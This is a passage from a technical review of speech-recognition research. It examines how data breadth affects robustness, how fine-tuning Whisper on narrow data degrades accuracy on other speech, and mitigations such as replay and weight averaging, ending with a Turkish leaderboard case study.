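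### Transcripts that differ between corpora

Ngo and colleagues attribute the clearer advantage on long recordings to the web collection's long, unsegmented audio, which academic corpora mostly lack. That is a difference in how developers segment recordings, not necessarily in the variety of speech.

Tian and colleagues found a related fault in OWSM's training data. To teach the model to handle long recordings, its developers spliced together consecutive clips from the same recording. Some recordings contain untranscribed speech, which ended up in the spliced audio but not in the text. A model trained on such examples learns to skip speech. The problem was worst in LibriSpeech, GigaSpeech and WenetSpeech, a large Mandarin corpus.

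To find bad examples, the team had an existing OWSM model transcribe the training data and ranked the examples in each corpus by how much its output differed from the reference text. They then discarded the worst 0%, 5%, 15% or 25% of examples and trained small models on individual corpora or groups of languages. Discarding some data gave the best result in 20 of 33 tests. For the full model, they removed 5% of most corpora, but 15% of LibriSpeech, 35% of GigaSpeech and 45% of WenetSpeech.

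On long GigaSpeech recordings, WER fell from 17.8% to 13.9%. Deleted words fell from 9.3% to 3.7%, which more than accounts for the improvement. A model can therefore perform poorly on long recordings because of faulty splicing, even if its training data cover many speakers and topics.

This experiment also provides some evidence about the effect of hours, because the team removed 27,000 hours, or 15% of the data, but kept all 25 corpora, so breadth changed little. Average WER on nine English test sets stayed at 8.5%, and translation improved. Tian and colleagues conclude that the original data may have been considerably redundant. They also restored punctuation and capitals in the training text, but they ignored both when scoring, and smaller experiments with filtering alone gave similar results.

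Eight of the nine English test sets match corpora in the training pool, so the unchanged average is weak evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar speech. On the ninth, WSJ, error rose slightly, from 3.8% to 4.0%. Too much filtering can also raise error. When filtering removed 45% of WenetSpeech, WER on short clips from that corpus rose from 18.9% to 19.8%.

### Two collections from the web

In a second comparison, Ngo's team trained models with 39 to 244 million parameters on the English part of YODAS, a public collection of YouTube audio. The YODAS models processed as much audio in total as the OLMoASR models but did worse at every size, by up to 2.7 points.

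This might suggest that one web collection has more useful variety than another. *YODAS* (Li, Takamichi and colleagues, 2024) describes searching YouTube for keywords from Wikipedia, then downloading other videos from each channel found, using only videos with a Creative Commons license. Expanding by channel may well produce many hours from the same few voices, but neither team measured this.

The captions are a more likely explanation. Across all languages, YODAS has about 86,000 hours with captions that users uploaded and 336,000 hours with captions from YouTube's speech recognizer. Ngo's team made an effort to filter machine captions out of its collection.

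Li's team tested how training on automatic captions affects a recognizer by training one English model on 100,000 utterances with uploaded captions and another on 100,000 with automatic captions. They first removed badly aligned examples from both sets.

| Type of error | Trained on uploaded captions (CER, %) | Trained on automatic captions (CER, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted characters | 7.5 | 26.6 |
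| Substituted characters | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Inserted characters | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| All errors | 14.9 | 32.3 |

The model trained on automatic captions substituted characters no more often than the other model but left out far more of them. The two training sets had equal numbers of utterances, but those with automatic captions averaged 3.2 seconds and the others 5.6 seconds, so the automatic set probably contained little more than half as much speech. Less training data would normally raise substitutions as well, so most of the extra omissions probably came from the captions themselves or from the way YouTube splits them into short pieces.

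Uploaded captions also need checking. As Li and colleagues tightened the alignment threshold for them, the error rate kept falling until the threshold became strict enough to favor short utterances. In *OWSM v4*, Peng, Shakeel and colleagues (2025) also report wrong language labels and misaligned text in YODAS, and they built a pipeline to clean the data before training.

The 2.7-point gap therefore measures the combined effect of recordings, captions and filtering. Training also repeated YODAS more often, because its English part has only 190,000 hours, though the subsampling runs suggest that the repetition did little harm. A test of breadth would need transcripts of the same quality for both collections, for example from running the same recognizer over both.

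### More speakers in the same number of hours

Breadth is easier to control when it means the number of speakers. In *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025) separately varied the number of speakers, the minutes of speech from each, and the number of accents. They used small training sets because they wanted to know what people collecting speech in a new language should prioritize.

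They started with MMS, a 300-million-parameter model from Meta that had already been through pre-training on speech in many languages, and fine-tuned it on labeled speech. They then tested it on accents missing from the fine-tuning data:

- In English, the main training speakers were Americans reading audiobooks. The test speakers had learned English as a second language, and their first languages were Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish, Arabic and Vietnamese.
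- In Spanish, the main training speakers were from Mexico and the test speakers from four regions of Spain.
- In Mandarin, the main training speakers were from Anhui province and the test speakers from seven other parts of China.

With five hours of English, going from one speaker to 15 lowered the CER on unfamiliar accents from 19.8% to 15.6%. Adding speakers also lowered it from 8.7% to 7.4% in Spanish and from 23.1% to 21.3% in Mandarin. In English and Spanish, most of the gain came from the first few additional speakers.

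A second set of runs divided a fixed amount of speech among five, ten or 15 people.

| Language and total speech | 5 speakers (CER, %) | 10 speakers (CER, %) | 15 speakers (CER, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, 5 hours | 17.3 | 15.9 | 15.7 |
| Spanish, 5 hours | 7.8 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Mandarin, 2.5 hours | 60.3 | 51.6 | 39.9 |

The drop in Mandarin is large, but those models barely worked. The Mandarin models in the first set of runs had at least twice as much speech, and their CERs of 23.1% and 21.3% were far lower than that of the model trained on 2.5 hours from 15 speakers. When a model has too little speech to learn the writing system, adding hours can help more than adding speakers.

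Beyond a certain amount of speech, extra hours from the same person may not help with unfamiliar accents at all. Yong's team trained English models on one American speaker at a time, using up to 40 hours from each. As the hours increased, error fell steadily on American speakers and on FLEURS, which has different readers and text, but stayed at about 20% on the non-native speakers. Five hours from 15 people gave a lower error rate on those non-native accents than 40 hours from one person.

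The same additional hours improved recognition of a familiar accent but not of unfamiliar ones, a difference that an average over both kinds of test would have hidden. This result is the clearest evidence in these experiments that hours and breadth have different effects.

More hours of speech help when they come from enough people. With the number of speakers fixed at 5, 10 or 15, more minutes from each speaker lowered error on unfamiliar accents. In Spanish, the benefit of more hours grew with the number of speakers. Yong and colleagues therefore recommend recruiting more speakers first, then recording as much as possible from each.

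Except in the single-speaker runs, the experiment used only about 20 hours of speech at most, compared with 960 in LibriSpeech. The English test set contains only six speakers, one for each first language, and the published standard deviations measure variation between training runs, not between test speakers. The base model had also been pre-trained on many voices before it was trained on the single American speaker. A network trained from scratch might depend even more on the number of speakers, or need more hours before extra speakers helped.

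An earlier experiment used more speech but stayed within LibriSpeech. *More Speaking or More Speakers?* (Berrebbi, Collobert and colleagues, 2022) compared wav2vec 2.0 with a self-training method, in which a recognizer learns from a small labeled set and then from its own transcripts of unlabeled audio. The experiment varied the speakers and hours in both the labeled and the unlabeled speech. Each row in the table below changes one thing from the row above. The error rates are for the harder LibriSpeech development set.

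| Labeled speech | Unlabeled speech | Self-training (WER, %) | wav2vec 2.0 Large (WER, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours, 24 speakers | 108 hours, 260 speakers | 28.3 | 52.6 |
| 10 hours, 120 speakers | 108 hours, 260 speakers | 23.2 | 49.7 |
| 10 hours, 120 speakers | 108 hours, 2,087 speakers | 21.1 | 46.8 |
| 10 hours, 120 speakers | 430 hours, 2,087 speakers | 15.2 | 22.5 |

Spreading ten labeled hours over five times as many speakers removed 18% of the self-trained model's errors but only 6% of wav2vec's. Wav2vec depended far more on the quantity of unlabeled audio, and quadrupling it cut the model's error by more than half. Self-training probably benefits more from labeled variety because the first model, trained only on the labeled speech, has to transcribe all the other speakers.

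The benefit of more speakers also levels off. Increasing the number of labeled speakers from 120 to 251, still with ten hours of speech, lowered the self-trained model's WER only from 23.2% to 23.0%. Each result comes from a single run, and some of the smaller differences run against the overall trend. More importantly, Berrebbi and colleagues trained and tested only on audiobooks. Their results show that extra hours are very useful for familiar speech, which is compatible with Yong's finding that extra hours from one person do not help with unfamiliar accents.

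### More accents among the same number of speakers

In Yong's experiments on speaker numbers, all the training speakers of a language shared one accent, so the gains from adding speakers must have come from other differences between their voices, their recordings or the text they read.

Yong's team tested accents separately by replacing speakers one at a time. In English, they began with 20 Americans, with an hour of speech each, and replaced up to four of them with speakers who each had a different accent (Irish, British, Canadian or New Zealand). The number of speakers and the total hours stayed the same. As they added accents, error on the non-native speakers fell at first and then rose again. Spanish followed the same pattern, but in Mandarin the extra accents did not help.

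Yong and colleagues conclude that accent diversity offers minimal benefits when the number of speakers is fixed. However, they tested only a mild form of diversity. Even the most varied English set was 80% American, and each additional accent came from a single person. The team chose this imbalance to reflect real collections, which usually have one or two dominant accents, and did not test a balanced set.

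The English training accents were also all native, while the test accents were all non-native. Training on New Zealand speech may help little with the vowels of a Korean speaker of English. The experiment can't show whether training on some non-native accents would help with others, which would be a more natural way to prepare for non-native speech. The Spanish and Mandarin experiments are better matched, since they used regional accents for both training and testing, and they showed no lasting benefit either.

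### Parallel experiments on images

Image researchers have asked the same question about CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match pictures with captions and is unusually robust to distribution shift. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, recovered the original captions for 463,622 ImageNet pictures and trained some models on the captions and others on the usual class labels. Both kinds had about the same effective robustness, well below CLIP's. Models trained on pictures from YFCC came closer to CLIP, even when they used almost no language. The team concludes that CLIP is robust because its training pictures are more diverse. But they compared different collections and did not vary diversity within one. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still treats the cause as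 an open question.

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) found that mixing data sources diluted the robustness of the better one. They trained CLIP models on 15 million pictures from YFCC, 15 million from LAION, or 15 million drawn equally from both. The effective robustness of the mixed models fell between that of the other two, even when they were trained on all 30 million pictures. The best source depended on the shift. Of six tested, stock photographs worked best for recognizing sketches, and pictures from Reddit worked best for objects in unusual positions. A mixture may still be the safer choice for a developer who doesn't know which shift to expect. A model trained on a mixture can also be more accurate than one trained on its best source without having higher effective robustness, so the result does not contradict the pooled speech models, which had lower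 raw error on unfamiliar recordings.

### Which kinds of breadth matter, and at what scale

Of the kinds of breadth, the number of speakers has the strongest evidence behind it. When the hours are fixed, adding speakers lowers error on unfamiliar accents, at least with a few hours of labeled speech and up to about 15 speakers. On familiar audiobook speech, the gains continue to somewhere around 100 or 200 speakers. LibriSpeech has more than 2,000, so a shortage of speakers is unlikely to explain why models trained on it fail on recordings of dinner parties.

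The remaining candidates are features that audiobooks share whoever reads them: careful speech, quiet rooms, and one person talking at a time. The speaker and accent experiments did not vary these. The web and academic collections differ in all three, and at 113,000 hours the web collection was better on unfamiliar speech. The choice of source therefore matters at a scale where more hours from the same source help little, but the collections' transcripts also differ, so the whole advantage cannot be credited to breadth.

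LibriSpeech falls between these two scales, which are several orders of magnitude apart. The most useful missing experiment would be to train one network on 960 hours of audiobooks and another on 960 hours of varied recordings, with equally careful transcripts, and test both on recordings of dinner parties and interviews. If the second network did much better, breadth could explain a large part of Whisper's advantage without the other 679,000 hours of training data.

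## Experiments that tune a broad recognizer on narrow data

Whisper can transcribe speech without tuning, so researchers can compare its error on the same recordings before and after tuning. Several teams have tuned it on one language, dialect or group of speakers and then tested it on other speech. Error on the other speech usually rose, and in some tests more than doubled. Tuning on more varied data, or changing the model's weights less, avoided much of this increase.

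### How tuning can damage a model

During fine-tuning, the software repeatedly transcribes a batch of recordings with the model, compares the output with the correct transcripts, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on that batch. It calculates each shift from that batch alone, even though the model uses the same weights to transcribe other recordings.

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) analyzed fine-tuning in a very simple network, f(x) = vᵀBx. B turns an input x into a few features, and v, the head, combines them into a prediction. Tuning changes B only in the directions in which the tuning inputs lie, so inputs that point in other directions keep their old features. But all inputs share the head, and once it has adapted to the new features, it no longer fits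 the old ones. They call this feature distortion.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and a model gets it right by computing the feature x₁ + x₂ and multiplying it by a head of 2. A developer then tunes the model on data in which x₂ is always 0 and the target is 3x₁, perhaps because the transcribers followed a different convention. If the steps are very small, tuning ends with the feature 1.36x₁ + x₂ and a head of 2.20. The model now fits the tuning data, since 1.36 × 2.20 is about 3, but for an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it gives 2.20 instead of 2, even though x₂ was 0 in every tuning example.

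Kumar's team tested the theory on ten image datasets with distribution shifts. Tuning the whole network gave an average accuracy of 85% on familiar images and 59% on shifted ones, while training only the head gave 83% and 66%. Stopping early did not solve the problem, but training the head first and then the whole network did, with accuracy on shifted images about 10 points higher than after ordinary tuning.

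The feature-distortion theory assumes that the original features are good, that the shift is large, and that tuning starts with an untrained head. Wav2vec 2.0 fits the last assumption because it gets a new output layer, but Whisper already has a working decoder. Kumar and colleagues compare full tuning with head-only training, not with a base model that could already do the task. Their experiments therefore don't establish that feature distortion causes Whisper's losses, though it is a plausible explanation.

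Tuning can also do harm without changing any features. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reported the result that Radford's team cites, a 9.2% gain on ImageNet with no average gain on seven other collections. Only a linear classifier on top of CLIP's fixed features was trained, so the features could not have become distorted. The classifier presumably learned to rely on cues that predict the labels better in ImageNet than elsewhere. A classifier trained on 16 labeled pictures per class matched untuned CLIP on ImageNet but was less accurate under distribution shift.

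Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues tuned CLIP both ways in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021). Their results suggest roughly how much each mechanism matters.

| Version of CLIP | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Mean accuracy on five shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Only the final layer tuned | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| All layers tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |

Tuning the final layer lowered performance on the shifted sets by 0.8 points, and tuning every layer lowered it by 4.8. Changing the features thus seems to have caused most of the drop, although a fully tuned network also has more ways to pick up dataset-specific cues. Tuning did not remove all the benefit of broad training, however. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that CLIP models tuned on ImageNet lose some effective robustness but keep a significant amount, while models trained only on ImageNet have none.

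### Tuning Whisper on a new language

Qian, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn and Don't Forget*, tuned Whisper large-v3 on 12 hours of read Irish from FLEURS. Whisper does not support Irish, and its WER on Irish was above 100%. The team also tried elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty to the training loss:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)²

The sum runs over all the weights. θ₀,ᵢ is the old value of weight i, and Fᵢ estimates how much that weight matters for an earlier task, here English FLEURS. Changing an important weight therefore adds a larger penalty, and λ scales the penalty for all the weights.

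| Test speech | Before tuning (WER, %) | After tuning (WER, %) | After tuning with EWC (WER, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish, FLEURS | 110.4 | 43.7 | 46.7 |
| Welsh, FLEURS | 27.5 | 96.8 | 78.7 |
| English, FLEURS | 4.1 | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| LibriSpeech | 3.7 | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| Artie | 5.6 | 13.0 | 9.0 |
| TED-LIUM | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

Twelve hours of tuning more than doubled the error on LibriSpeech and Artie. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) prevented two-thirds of the rise on LibriSpeech and about half of it on Artie, but made the result on Irish three points worse. It helped less with Welsh, which by the team's measure depends on many of the same weights as Irish.

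Some of these losses may come from confusion between Irish and English, so the cause may not be mainly acoustic. Whisper's decoder starts from a tag that names the language, and it had no tag for Irish. The Irish score in the table matches the version that Qian and colleagues tuned under the English tag. If they also used that version for the English tests, they were testing a model trained to write Irish under the English tag. The small change on TED-LIUM also doesn't fit a simple loss of acoustic range, because its lectures differ more from short read sentences than LibriSpeech and Artie do.

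### Tuning on one variety of a language

Carvalho and colleagues tuned Whisper large-v3 on ten European Portuguese corpora combined, which lowered error on unseen European Portuguese collections. Mean WER also fell on African and Asian Portuguese, from 29.0% to 24.0%, but it rose from 22.2% to 27.0% on Brazilian Portuguese and from 7.2% to 8.8% on English. Across 21 languages in FLEURS, average error rose from 12.1% to 16.3%, though this average mixes word and character error rates. Whether tuning appears to destroy robustness therefore depends on the test sets.

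Swiss German has no standard written form, so its transcripts are usually in Standard German. In *Spaiche* (Sicard, Gillioz and Pyszkowski, 2023), tuning Whisper medium on Swiss German lowered WER from 36.8% to 21.2% on one collection of dialect recordings but raised it from 10.5% to 16.6% on Standard German from FLEURS.

A second Swiss German study shows that the format of the tuning data can matter as much as the sound. In *Fine-tuning Whisper on Low-Resource Languages for Real-World Applications*, Timmel, Paonessa and colleagues (2024) tuned Whisper large-v2 on about 500 hours of separate sentences, each padded with silence to 30 seconds. They tuned a second copy of the model on the same sentences joined into longer clips. For a third copy, they added 406 hours of Swiss television and 125 hours of German Common Voice. The table gives BLEU scores, which are higher when more word sequences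 match a reference translation.

| Tuning data | Test sentences from one of the tuning corpora (BLEU) | Television (BLEU) | Doctor–patient call (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 63.6 | 48.9 |
| Separate sentences | 77.4 | 47.6 | 35.0 |
| Sentences joined into longer clips | 76.6 | 51.6 | 47.2 |
| Joined sentences, television and Common Voice | 78.1 | 64.7 | 51.4 |

Tuning the model on separate sentences improved results by 13 points on the matching test set but worsened them by 16 on television and 14 on the telephone call. The model also stopped producing timestamps, which subtitles need. Joining the same sentences into longer clips recovered 12 of the 14 points lost on the call, but only 4 of the 16 lost on television. Most of the loss on the call therefore came from training on short clips, not from the voices or recording conditions.

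The last row comes closest in these studies to a control for the effect of tuning itself. The developers tuned the same starting model in much the same way but on a broader mix of data, and it beat the untuned model on all six test sets. The mix included television speech, so television was no longer unfamiliar to the model. It still contained no medical calls, yet the tuned model scored higher than the untuned one on the medical call, a single 13-minute conversation. Whisper large-v2 generated the transcripts for the added television speech, so training on them probably kept the model close to its earlier behavior.

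### Tuning within English

The studies above changed the language or dialect along with the recordings. Plantinga, Yoo and Dhir (2023) stayed within English in *Continual Learning for End-to-End ASR by Averaging Domain Experts*, so their results are more relevant to LibriSpeech tuning. They tuned separate copies of Whisper's small English model on company earnings calls (SPGISpeech), interviews (CORAAL) and dinner-party conversation (DiPCo).

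| Tuning data | Earnings calls (WER, %) | CORAAL (WER, %) | Dinner parties (WER, %) | LibriSpeech test-clean (WER, %) | LibriSpeech test-other (WER, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.94 | 18.8 | 48.5 | 3.35 | 7.55 |
| Earnings calls | 2.87 | 22.6 | 50.1 | 5.50 | 11.1 |
| CORAAL | 4.58 | 12.4 | 44.3 | 3.82 | 9.01 |
| Dinner parties | 4.31 | 18.2 | 44.0 | 3.26 | 7.63 |

Tuning on earnings calls is a clear case of acoustic narrowing, because error fell on the calls and rose on everything else. Tuning on CORAAL made audiobooks worse but improved both earnings calls and dinner parties. Tuning on dinner parties did almost no harm anywhere. One explanation is that tuning on difficult, conversational recordings helps a model with other speech, while tuning on clean business speech does not. But the dinner-party model may also have changed less, because DiPCo, the dinner-party dataset, has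 only 2.7 hours outside its test set, while the team used roughly 500 hours of earnings calls.

The effect of tuning also depended on the starting model. When Plantinga and colleagues tuned an NVIDIA CTC model on earnings calls, its WER on CORAAL fell from 28.6% to 23.9%, whereas Whisper's had risen.

None of these experiments included a control with equal further training on broad data, so some of the damage may come from training settings, such as the learning rate, rather than the narrow data. Wortsman and colleagues found that CLIP models fine-tuned with two different learning rates differed by only 0.3 points in ImageNet accuracy but by as much as 8 points in accuracy under distribution shift.

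### Replaying old data and tuning fewer layers

Replay mixes some of the earlier training data into the tuning data, so that each update also reduces the error on some of the older speech. Pekarek Rosin and Wermter (2023), in *Replay to Remember*, tested replay on a German home assistant for older people. They collected about three hours of voice commands from 30 speakers aged 50 to 99. They started with a small Whisper model that other developers had tuned on German Common Voice.

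| Layers tuned | Replay from Common Voice | Older speakers' commands (WER, %) | Common Voice (WER, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.4 | 11.2 |
| All | none | 2.2 | 29.1 |
| Last six of encoder and decoder | none | 3.2 | 24.5 |
| Last six of encoder and decoder | 10% | 3.0 | 18.1 |
| Last six of decoder | 20% | 4.9 | 16.8 |

Tuning half the layers reduced the damage but made results on the commands about one point worse. Adding 10% replay reduced the damage further without hurting results on the commands. Even so, all the tuned versions did worse on Common Voice than the small Whisper model did before any tuning on German, when its WER was 15.2%.

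Replay puts Common Voice back into the training data, so testing whether the model remains robust to other speech requires a test set from a third source. Replay also requires suitable old data, and because Whisper's training set is not public, developers have to use a substitute.

Pekarek Rosin and Wermter also tuned two models from the wav2vec family, XLSR-53 and XLS-R, and both lost far more accuracy than Whisper. XLSR-53's WER on Common Voice rose from 12.8% to 55.0%, and 20% replay reduced it only to 31.6%. Sicard and colleagues saw a similar loss in a larger XLS-R model, whose WER on Standard German rose from 10.2% to 47.9%. These results don't establish that the architecture is responsible, because the wav2vec models had a learning rate ten times Whisper's in the first study and more passes over the data in the second. In a more closely matched comparison in Kazakh, *Winning the Leaderboard,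 Losing the Distribution* (Gündüz, 2026) found the reverse, with tuning hurting an encoder-decoder and helping a CTC model.

Developers can give layers different learning rates instead of freezing some of them. When Plantinga's team tuned Whisper on CORAAL with one rate throughout, WER fell from 18.8% to 14.4% on CORAAL but rose from 7.6% to 11.8% on LibriSpeech test-other. They then gave each encoder layer 0.9 times the rate of the layer above it and gave the decoder the lowest rate of all. WER was 12.4% on CORAAL and 9.0% on test-other, both lower than with the uniform rate. The uniform rate had evidently damaged features that were also useful for recognizing the CORAAL interviews.

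### Averaging weights

Wortsman and colleagues tune a model in the ordinary way and then mix its weights with those of the base model. Their method, WiSE-FT, uses the formula

θ(α) = α · θ_FT + (1 − α) · θ₀

where θ₀ stands for the base model's weights and θ_FT for the tuned model's. Setting α to 0 gives back the base model, and setting it to 1 gives the tuned one. Raising α generally trades the base model's performance on other data for a better fit to the tuning data. The result is a single network of the original size, and a developer can try several values of α without further training.

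With images, the best mixtures can outperform both the base model and the tuned one. At α = 0.5, the mixture of CLIP and its fully tuned version did so on both measures, scoring 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the shifted sets. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 for developers who know nothing about the data their model will be used on. They tested only image classifiers, and Gündüz found no gain from the method for a Turkish version of Whisper.

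In speech, researchers have more often averaged several tuned models. Plantinga and colleagues averaged, with equal weights, their three Whisper models tuned for earnings calls, CORAAL and dinner parties. The averaged model had a WER of 3.41% on earnings calls, 15.7% on CORAAL and 43.0% on dinner parties, all better than untuned Whisper. Its WERs on LibriSpeech, 3.39% and 7.74%, were almost the same as untuned Whisper's. It kept a good part of each tuned model's gain and avoided nearly all of the earnings-call model's loss of accuracy on audiobooks.

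Averaging models' weights works only if the models are still similar enough. Plantinga's team first tuned Whisper on all 5,000 hours of earnings calls, but averaging that model with the others gave a WER close to 100%. They then used about a tenth of the data. They suspect that the longer tuning had rearranged the weights so much that weights in the same position no longer had the same function in both models. This could make the average useless even if each model worked well alone, but the team did not test this explanation.

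Carvalho and colleagues tuned ten copies of Whisper, one on each Portuguese corpus, and compared eleven ways of merging them. A plain average had a WER of 10.2% on the ten tuning domains, compared with 8.5% for the model tuned on all ten together. But the averaged model avoided the losses on other data. Its WER was 21.4% on Brazilian Portuguese, 7.1% on English and 11.8% on FLEURS, all slightly better than untuned Whisper. A more elaborate method, TSV-M, keeps the largest components of each model's weight changes and reduces the overlap between them. It had the lowest WER on unseen European Portuguese, 16.1%, but its WER on FLEURS was 13.5%, worse than the plain average.

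Averaging may not be the only reason the averaged model lost less. The jointly tuned model made ten passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.00001, whereas the separate models made three passes at a fifth of that rate. A jointly tuned model trained with three passes at the lower rate might also have lost less, but the paper does not include one.

Ducorroy and Riad (2025), in *Robust fine-tuning of speech recognition models via model merging*, used averaging to improve accuracy on the target speech itself. They tuned Whisper large-v3 on 289 hours of speech from people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy, which can make speech hard to understand. Ordinary tuning lowered WER from 33.7% to 15.0%. Averaging 30 versions saved during one training run gave 13.9%, and averaging the best versions from 30 separate runs gave 13.2%. The team measured these rates on the same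 development recordings it used to choose the versions, but averaging separate runs also helped on a hidden test set, where WER fell from 14.5% to 11.2%. They did not test typical speech, so they did not measure forgetting.

Ducorroy and Riad suggest that larger models benefit more from averaging, partly because large-v3-turbo, a version with a much smaller decoder, improved only from 20.8% to 20.3%. But the smallest model they tested improved the most, from 43.6% to 31.4%. *Selective Attention Merging for low resource tasks* (2025), which merged Whisper models tuned on children's speech and on LibriSpeech, also reports larger benefits for smaller models.

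### When the target domain is what matters

A developer with labeled speech from the intended use can usually reduce error sharply by tuning, sometimes with very little data. In Ducorroy and Riad's experiments on impaired speech, tuning on one hour of speech lowered WER from 33.7% to 21.2%, and ten hours lowered it to 18.5%. Ten hours of telephone speech had a similar effect on Google's pooled model. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026) reports a character error rate of 7.81% from tuning and averaging a public recognizer, compared with 15.26% for the official baseline on the same test.

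For some of these users, the untuned model is hardly usable. In Irish, untuned Whisper made more errors than there were words in the reference transcript. For the older Germans giving commands to a home assistant, a drop in error rate from 18.4% to 2.2% could matter much more than a worse score on Common Voice.

A developer can also keep the base model for recordings outside the narrow domain. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so removing the extra weights restores the base model exactly. For Irish, Qian and colleagues reached a WER of 54.8% with LoRA, worse than the 43.7% they reached with full tuning. The software must also identify which recordings need the extra weights, which is easier when that depends on a language setting than when it depends on background noise.

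The target also has to be the speech that the recognizer will receive in use, which a held-out part of the tuning corpus may not represent. Timmel and colleagues' model for separate sentences seemed much better than the untuned model when tested on sentences from one of its own tuning corpora, but it was worse at subtitling Swiss television.

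## A Turkish leaderboard winner that lost to the model it was tuned from

In June 2026, a version of Whisper tuned on 997.2 hours of Turkish led a public leaderboard for Turkish speech recognition. But it made more errors than the untuned model on noisy recordings that the leaderboard's maintainer keeps private. Gündüz, who developed the tuned version, investigated why, tried to fix the problem, and tested whether it also occurs in another language and another type of recognizer. The term "acoustic narrowing" comes from this work.

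### How the entry scored

The leaderboard is a community project on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Its maintainer runs every submitted model with the same software, so developers don't report their own scores.

Gündüz used LoRA to tune Whisper large-v3-turbo, which has 4 decoder layers instead of large-v3's 32. One podcast collection supplied 54% of the tuning data. The rest included YouTube speech, lectures and 57 hours from the training portion of Common Voice 17, one of the board's test sets.

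| Test set | Access | Tuned entry (WER, %) | Untuned turbo, its base (WER, %) | Untuned large-v3 (WER, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MediaSpeech (media channels on YouTube) | public | 9.02 | 12.17 | 11.93 |
| Common Voice 17 | public | 8.73 | – | 9.53 |
| TurkishVoice (synthetic news speech) | public | 11.92 | 11.54 | 10.67 |
| Medical speech | private | 6.05 | 6.18 | 6.03 |
| Noisy recordings | private | 12.82 | 11.87 | 11.35 |

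The entry ranked first on MediaSpeech, Common Voice and the average of all five sets. It came fourth on the noisy recordings, behind three untuned versions of Whisper. The paper mostly compares the entry with large-v3, which makes tuning look more harmful than it was. Compared with the model it was tuned from, the entry was 0.95 points worse on the noisy recordings and 0.38 points worse on the synthetic speech, but 3.15 points better on MediaSpeech.

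Gündüz attributes the pattern to what the tuning data covered, since the entry won clearly on the two sets that most resembled that data. The Common Voice result is weak evidence of skill because some speakers appear in both the training and test portions. The noisy set also shows little by itself, because only its maintainer, who describes it as about 18 hours of real-world recordings, can inspect it or run models on it. Gündüz therefore treats the result on that set as a warning and bases the argument on public data.

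The developer's own tests had not shown the loss on synthetic speech. *RsGoksel_ITU_Mainframe*, the model card that Gündüz published with the entry, reports a WER of 8.53% for the entry on a sample of the synthetic set, next to the 10.40% that the leaderboard then listed for untuned turbo. The two figures were not comparable because they came from different samples and different software. When the maintainer scored both models, turbo did better.

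The card also reports that tuning on 886 of the 997 hours worked as well as tuning on all of them, and attributes the entry's gains to Whisper's original training rather than the amount of tuning data. Removing 11% of the data is too small a change to support that conclusion.

### One hundred sentences in twenty conditions

A second team, from a software certification center at Gündüz's university, tested the models on public recordings. The center had supplied computers for the project but had no part in choosing the models. The team took 100 sentences from the Turkish part of FLEURS, checked the transcripts by hand, and made 20 versions of each recording: the clean original, three levels of background noise, four levels of compression with Opus (a codec common in internet calls), and the 12 combinations of noise and compression.

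Gündüz supplied the entry and four later models that descended from it.

| Model | Clean (WER, %) | All 20 conditions (WER, %) | Points worse than base (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned turbo | 6.55 | 10.92 | – |
| Tuned on the most varied mixture | 7.43 | 12.24 | 1.32 (0.19 to 2.69) |
| Tuned with added noise and echo | 7.95 | 13.11 | 2.18 (0.79 to 3.93) |
| Average of the noise-tuned model and the entry | 8.71 | 13.13 | 2.20 (0.79 to 3.97) |
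| Leaderboard entry | 9.18 | 13.49 | 2.56 (1.14 to 4.22) |
| Tuned mainly on synthetic news | 10.58 | 15.27 | 4.35 (2.87 to 6.16) |

The untuned base beat all five, and none of the intervals includes zero. Gündüz calculated the intervals by resampling whole sentences, keeping the 20 versions of each together because they share a speaker and a text. The sample is small, though, and on the clean recordings alone, the two smallest gaps could be due to chance.

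Differences in scoring don't explain the gap. When the second team used its own normalizer to rescore the model tuned on the most varied mixture, the result changed by only about 0.3 points.

The noise and compression did not cause the loss, though. The entry's WER was 2.6 points higher than its base's on clean recordings, 2.9 with noise, 2.3 with compression and 2.6 with both. Adding both to the clean recordings raised each model's WER by about 6.4 points, so tuning did not make the model more sensitive to noise. Tuning worsened its recognition of these read sentences in every condition, and the cause could be their wording or speaking style as much as their sound.

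Gündüz accepts that the name is imprecise. The term covers a loss on whole domains, which differ in topic, speakers and style as well as recording conditions. Isolating the effect of sound would require tuning and testing models on the same text recorded under different conditions, which Gündüz did not do.

The model tuned on the most varied mixture lost about half as much as the entry, and the one tuned mainly on synthetic news lost the most. This fits the idea that broader tuning data protects a model, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of breadth. The noise-tuned model was built from the entry, and the varied-mixture model was built from the noise-tuned one. The varied-mixture model had therefore gone through two more rounds of training than the entry, both with artificially distorted audio.

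The loss on FLEURS is surprising because the entry's tuning data included 8.3 hours of it. The paper also says that Gündüz used the FLEURS development set to decide when to stop tuning, although the model card names a set of broadcast speech. If the paper is right, checking against FLEURS during tuning did not prevent the loss. Early stopping picks the best tuned version, but it can't show that every tuned version is worse than the base model unless the developer scores the base model too.

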